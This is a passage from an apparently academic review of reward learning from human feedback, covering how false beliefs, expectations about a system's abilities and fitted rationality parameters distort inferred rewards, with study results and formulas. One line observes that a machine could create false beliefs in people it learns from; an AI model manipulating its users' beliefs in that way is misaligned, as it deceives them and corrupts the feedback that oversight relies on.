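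| What the maps showed | Effect through rated risk | 95 per cent interval | Direct effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −0.593 | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.475 |
| Ice | −0.327 | −0.547 to −0.149 | −0.662 |

Rated risk therefore accounts for a little over half of the text's total effect on grass and about a third on ice, though the two indirect effects did not differ significantly. The direct effects are also substantial. One rating on a five-point scale probably misses part of what people believed. Some participants may also have treated the text as an instruction, although the researchers worded it as a description of the ground to discourage this. Shaheen and colleagues add that planning may have felt harder on dangerous ground. The researchers randomised the text but not the beliefs, so the link from rated risk to feedback is a correlation, even after adjusting for participants'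 earlier ratings and planning.

The trial is still good evidence that people's feedback changes when their picture of the world changes, even if their goal stays the same. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on the kind of feedback. They did not train a learner on the results, so the trial doesn't show how wrong the inferred rewards would have been. The texts were also blunter than most information people get about a real environment.

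The reassuring text worked on people looking at ice as well as on those looking at grass. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct false beliefs, but it also means that a machine could create them.

### Beliefs about the machine

People who train an AI system also act on beliefs about what the system can do. Dandekar and colleagues studied this by asking three groups of people to compare pairs of driving clips. Beforehand, one group watched a short video of a self-driving car obeying the law and overtaking safely, another watched the car drift between lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. In each pair, one car drove cautiously and the other drove faster, in a way that would be dangerous if it made a mistake.

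After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and balanced the groups, each group had 46 participants. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we drew one person at random from each group, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious of the two about 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers in which participants had extremely high confidence.

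A learner that ignored these beliefs could mistake a fear that the car will crash for a dislike of overtaking. Dandekar and colleagues argue that labellers, who give such feedback, should usually judge behaviour by what the system will be able to do after training, rather than assume it will act perfectly. For example, a route along a cliff is good only if the car can stay on it. They prove that, under idealised conditions, if a labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ). A tighter version weights each misjudgement by how often the trained system reaches that situation, so a mistake about a situation it rarely reaches causes little loss.

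They also trained simulated agents on a small grid with cliffs. An agent that made no random moves scored an average of 7.92 with labellers who knew this, and 3.49 with labellers who thought it moved randomly 10 per cent of the time. When half of the agent's moves were random, it scored −7.36 with labellers who knew this and −8.45 with labellers who expected no random moves. But an agent with 10 per cent random moves scored higher with labellers who expected none (3.11) than with those who expected the right rate (1.47). Correcting the labellers' beliefs therefore usually improved the result in these simulations, but not always.

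Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about the system's known limitations, or repeatedly showing them what it currently does. They warn that the examples must be representative. A company that hid its car's failures would also change labellers' preferences between clips, but the car would then learn from preferences based on a false belief.

### Remedies that adjust β

Other researchers leave people's beliefs alone and adjust the learner's estimate of how well they choose. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) fits a separate β to each kind of feedback. The researchers ask people to pursue a known goal, find the β that best explains what those people do, and use that β when the goal is unknown.

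People may be clumsy at steering a robot but good at saying which of two routes they prefer. A learner that accounts for this can ask for comparisons instead of demonstrations. In simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, even if it was equally low for both. A demonstration is a choice among many routes, and a careless person often picks one that reveals little. In a comparison, the learner can select the two routes so that either answer is informative.

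Switching to another kind of feedback is a good remedy for clumsiness but not for a false belief. Shaheen and colleagues found that beliefs about slipping affected corrections and obstacles as well as choices between routes. Someone who thinks a shortcut is dangerous is as likely to vote against it as to steer around it.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested fitted values of β on simulated people with systematic biases. Compared with a default β of 1, fitting improved the inferred rewards when people were short-sighted and when they judged an experience by its most intense moment. It did not improve them when people were optimistic, the only one of the three biases that involves a false belief about the dynamics.

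The simulations suggest why. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting β was nearly the same whatever they wanted, so a value estimated on one goal could be used for another. For optimists, β varied with the goal, and at extreme settings of optimism the exponential rule could not reproduce their behaviour well under any reward function. Optimism is one kind of false belief, and an unusual one because it depends on what the person wants. A fixed mistake, such as relying on an old timetable, might leave β more stable, but the learner still could not tell from a lower β that the timetable was old.

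Fitting β can limit the harm from a false belief by making the learner less confident. Ghosal and colleagues found that underestimating β was much less harmful than overestimating it, because a learner with a lower β assigns mistakes a higher probability and so infers less from them.

In a study of seven people, fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. The controls people used to give demonstrations slipped, so some of their errors may have come from wrong expectations about what a button would do.

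Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and give every individual answer its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that the answer reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. If three answers out of four are biased and the judge scores them this way, the three together carry a weight of 0.15 against 0.95 for the fourth. The learner can therefore side with the minority, which it could not do if it lowered β equally for every answer.

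The researchers tested this on questions designed to elicit about thirty cognitive biases. They built the training data so that the biased answer won three out of four comparisons. The resulting language model gave the unbiased answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training and about 1.7 per cent for models trained with a fixed β.

This is a large improvement, but it depended on how accurately the judge detected bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55 per cent, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used questions with known answers to correct the judge and to choose k and θ, and no such answers exist for what Alice likes.

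The method could help with a false belief only if the judge can see the mistake. In Horter and colleagues' main example, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is a false belief as well as a bias, and the judge can recognise it from the answer alone. But the judge cannot tell from someone's visit to a fast-food shop that the visitor is wrong about a door.

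Setting β to nearly 0 on the two courtyard trips would help, but the judge would have to diagnose the false belief first. The fix would still fail if all Alice's trips depended on the building, because the learner would have no evidence left.

The method could also make the fourth misdiagnosis routinely, if the judge flagged unfamiliar values as biases. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret answers only in situations where psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That limit is reasonable for the Linda problem, where one answer is logically wrong, but it protects Norma less because her choice of oil could look like an ordinary failure to pick what she enjoys most.

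### Asking about neglected features

Adjusting β can't reveal what the kitchen robot is missing. Bobu and colleagues' robot at least treated a low β as a sign that its list of features was inadequate. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot ask about the features it is unsure of.

The robot first sorts its features into those that a person's demonstrations handled well, those that the person neglected, and those that are irrelevant to the task. It uses the variation in the demonstrations to find the neglected features and a language model to pick out the irrelevant ones. It keeps what it learned about the well-handled features, discards what it seemed to learn about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have almost no influence on the reward. It then asks the person to choose between two movements that differ mainly in a neglected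 feature, and it can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

For example, someone may teach a robot to carry coffee safely past a laptop but forget to teach it to keep the cup away from people. The robot would then show two movements that pass a person at different distances. In simulations, discarding the misleading evidence in this way outperformed a standard method by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in one of the 20 configurations the researchers tested.

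In a study of 12 people, the new starting assumptions and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But participants did not report being able to express themselves significantly better, and some disliked having to concentrate on one feature. The simulations gave some support to this objection. When only one feature was neglected, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because answers about that feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others.

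This remedy works well when a person knows what matters but failed to show it. It helps less when the robot lacks a distinction, because the robot can ask only about features on its list. If "contains animal products" isn't on the list, the robot can't ask about it. If it is on the list but the language model labels it irrelevant to cooking vegetables, the robot starts by assuming that Norma hardly cares about it. When the robot then asks her to focus on something else, it interprets her answer as if that were all she considered, so no answer she gives can correct the assumption. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the initial sorting carry over into what the robot learns. Their study of 12 people did not test how often this happens, because they gave the robot the correct sorting.

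Norma could solve the problem by saying that she is a vegan, provided that the robot can add a feature when someone mentions one.

### Which choices deserve deference

Economists face a similar problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They usually rely on what people choose, but people sometimes misunderstand their options. Bernheim and Taubinsky therefore recommend deciding first which choices merit deference, and using only those to judge what is good for someone. They write the person's problem as

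max u(g(x)), over all x in X

where X is the set of available actions, g(x) is the outcome of action x, and u is how good the person judges that outcome to be. Anyone who objects to a choice must think that the person misunderstood X, misunderstood g, failed to find the maximum, or used the wrong u.

Bernheim and Taubinsky accept the first two objections, which they call *characterization failure*. They reject the fourth, because it is only a difference of opinion about what makes a good life. They are wary of the third, because an observer who doesn't know u can seldom show that someone failed to maximise it. For example, a person who gives in to temptation may be weak-willed, or may want something different when the reward is close.

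Their distinction is close to the one between construal and rationality. Alice's belief about the door is a mistake about X or g, so a learner may discount the trips it affected. The distinction also separates the two lottery-ticket buyers whom a theory based only on behaviour treats alike. The buyer who overestimates the odds has misunderstood the ticket, while the one who can quote them correctly may simply like long shots.

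Bernheim and Taubinsky count a choice as a mistake only if the person would choose differently from the same options in some other situation, and the original choice rested on a picture of the options that conflicts with information the person had. Telling Alice about the door tests the first condition. The second depends on what information she already had. If she had walked by a sign saying that the building was open, her visits to the fast-food shop would count as mistakes. If nothing had ever suggested that it was open, they would not fit the definition exactly. But the underlying principle is to defer to correctly informed judgements, and Alice's judgement was not correctly informed.

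Harder cases arise when choices conflict and nobody has misunderstood anything. Their example is Norman, who orders lunch a week ahead. Whether he picks a sandwich or a salad depends on whether he orders at 1pm, just after eating, or at 4pm, when he is hungry. Hunger may make his judgement worse or better. He may also care about when he orders each meal as well as which one he gets, in which case there is no bias. His choices can't show which of these explanations is right, so the economist needs other evidence.

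Without it, Bernheim and Taubinsky would defer to both choices. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, counting only choices that merit deference. If Alice orders from the bakery at night but buys fast food when she smells it, the rule ranks neither above the other. A learner that followed this rule could correct her belief about the door, but would have no grounds for overruling her choice of fast food. It would help the procrastinator less than many people would want to, but it would also be less likely to override a value it didn't understand.

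### Whether better prediction is enough

A defender of the single-error view could reply that none of this matters if the learner predicts behaviour well enough. That is true for some purposes. A shop deciding how much coffee to brew needs to know where Alice will go, not why. Hong and colleagues' bound seems to extend the point to values, since under its assumptions a more accurate model of behaviour limits the error in the inferred reward.

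But in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, a close fit to behaviour did not guarantee the right reward. For very short-sighted people, with a discount factor of 0.1, the exponential rule matched behaviour almost perfectly and β hardly varied between goals. The learner still did worse than one that knew about the short-sightedness, because many different rewards fitted the behaviour about equally well. This doesn't contradict the bound, which allows large errors in the inferred reward when behaviour barely changes with the reward. Horter and colleagues' fixed-β models failed differently. They rarely gave the unbiased answer because they had learned to predict the biased labels in their training data.

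Prediction also becomes harder once the learner acts on its conclusions. A model in which Alice prefers fast food and a model in which she doesn't know about the door can predict the same trips until someone tells her about it. After that, their predictions differ, so an assistant that can tell her has to choose between them.

The defender can reply that a good model should also predict this, along with what she would order the night before and whether she would commit to it. This version of the objection is better, and it fits much of the evidence on informing people. But to make all these predictions, a model would have to represent the difference between lacking information and giving in to temptation, whatever its designers called the parts. And a learner that correctly predicted both Alice's order at night and her purchase the next day would still have to choose which one to help her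 with.
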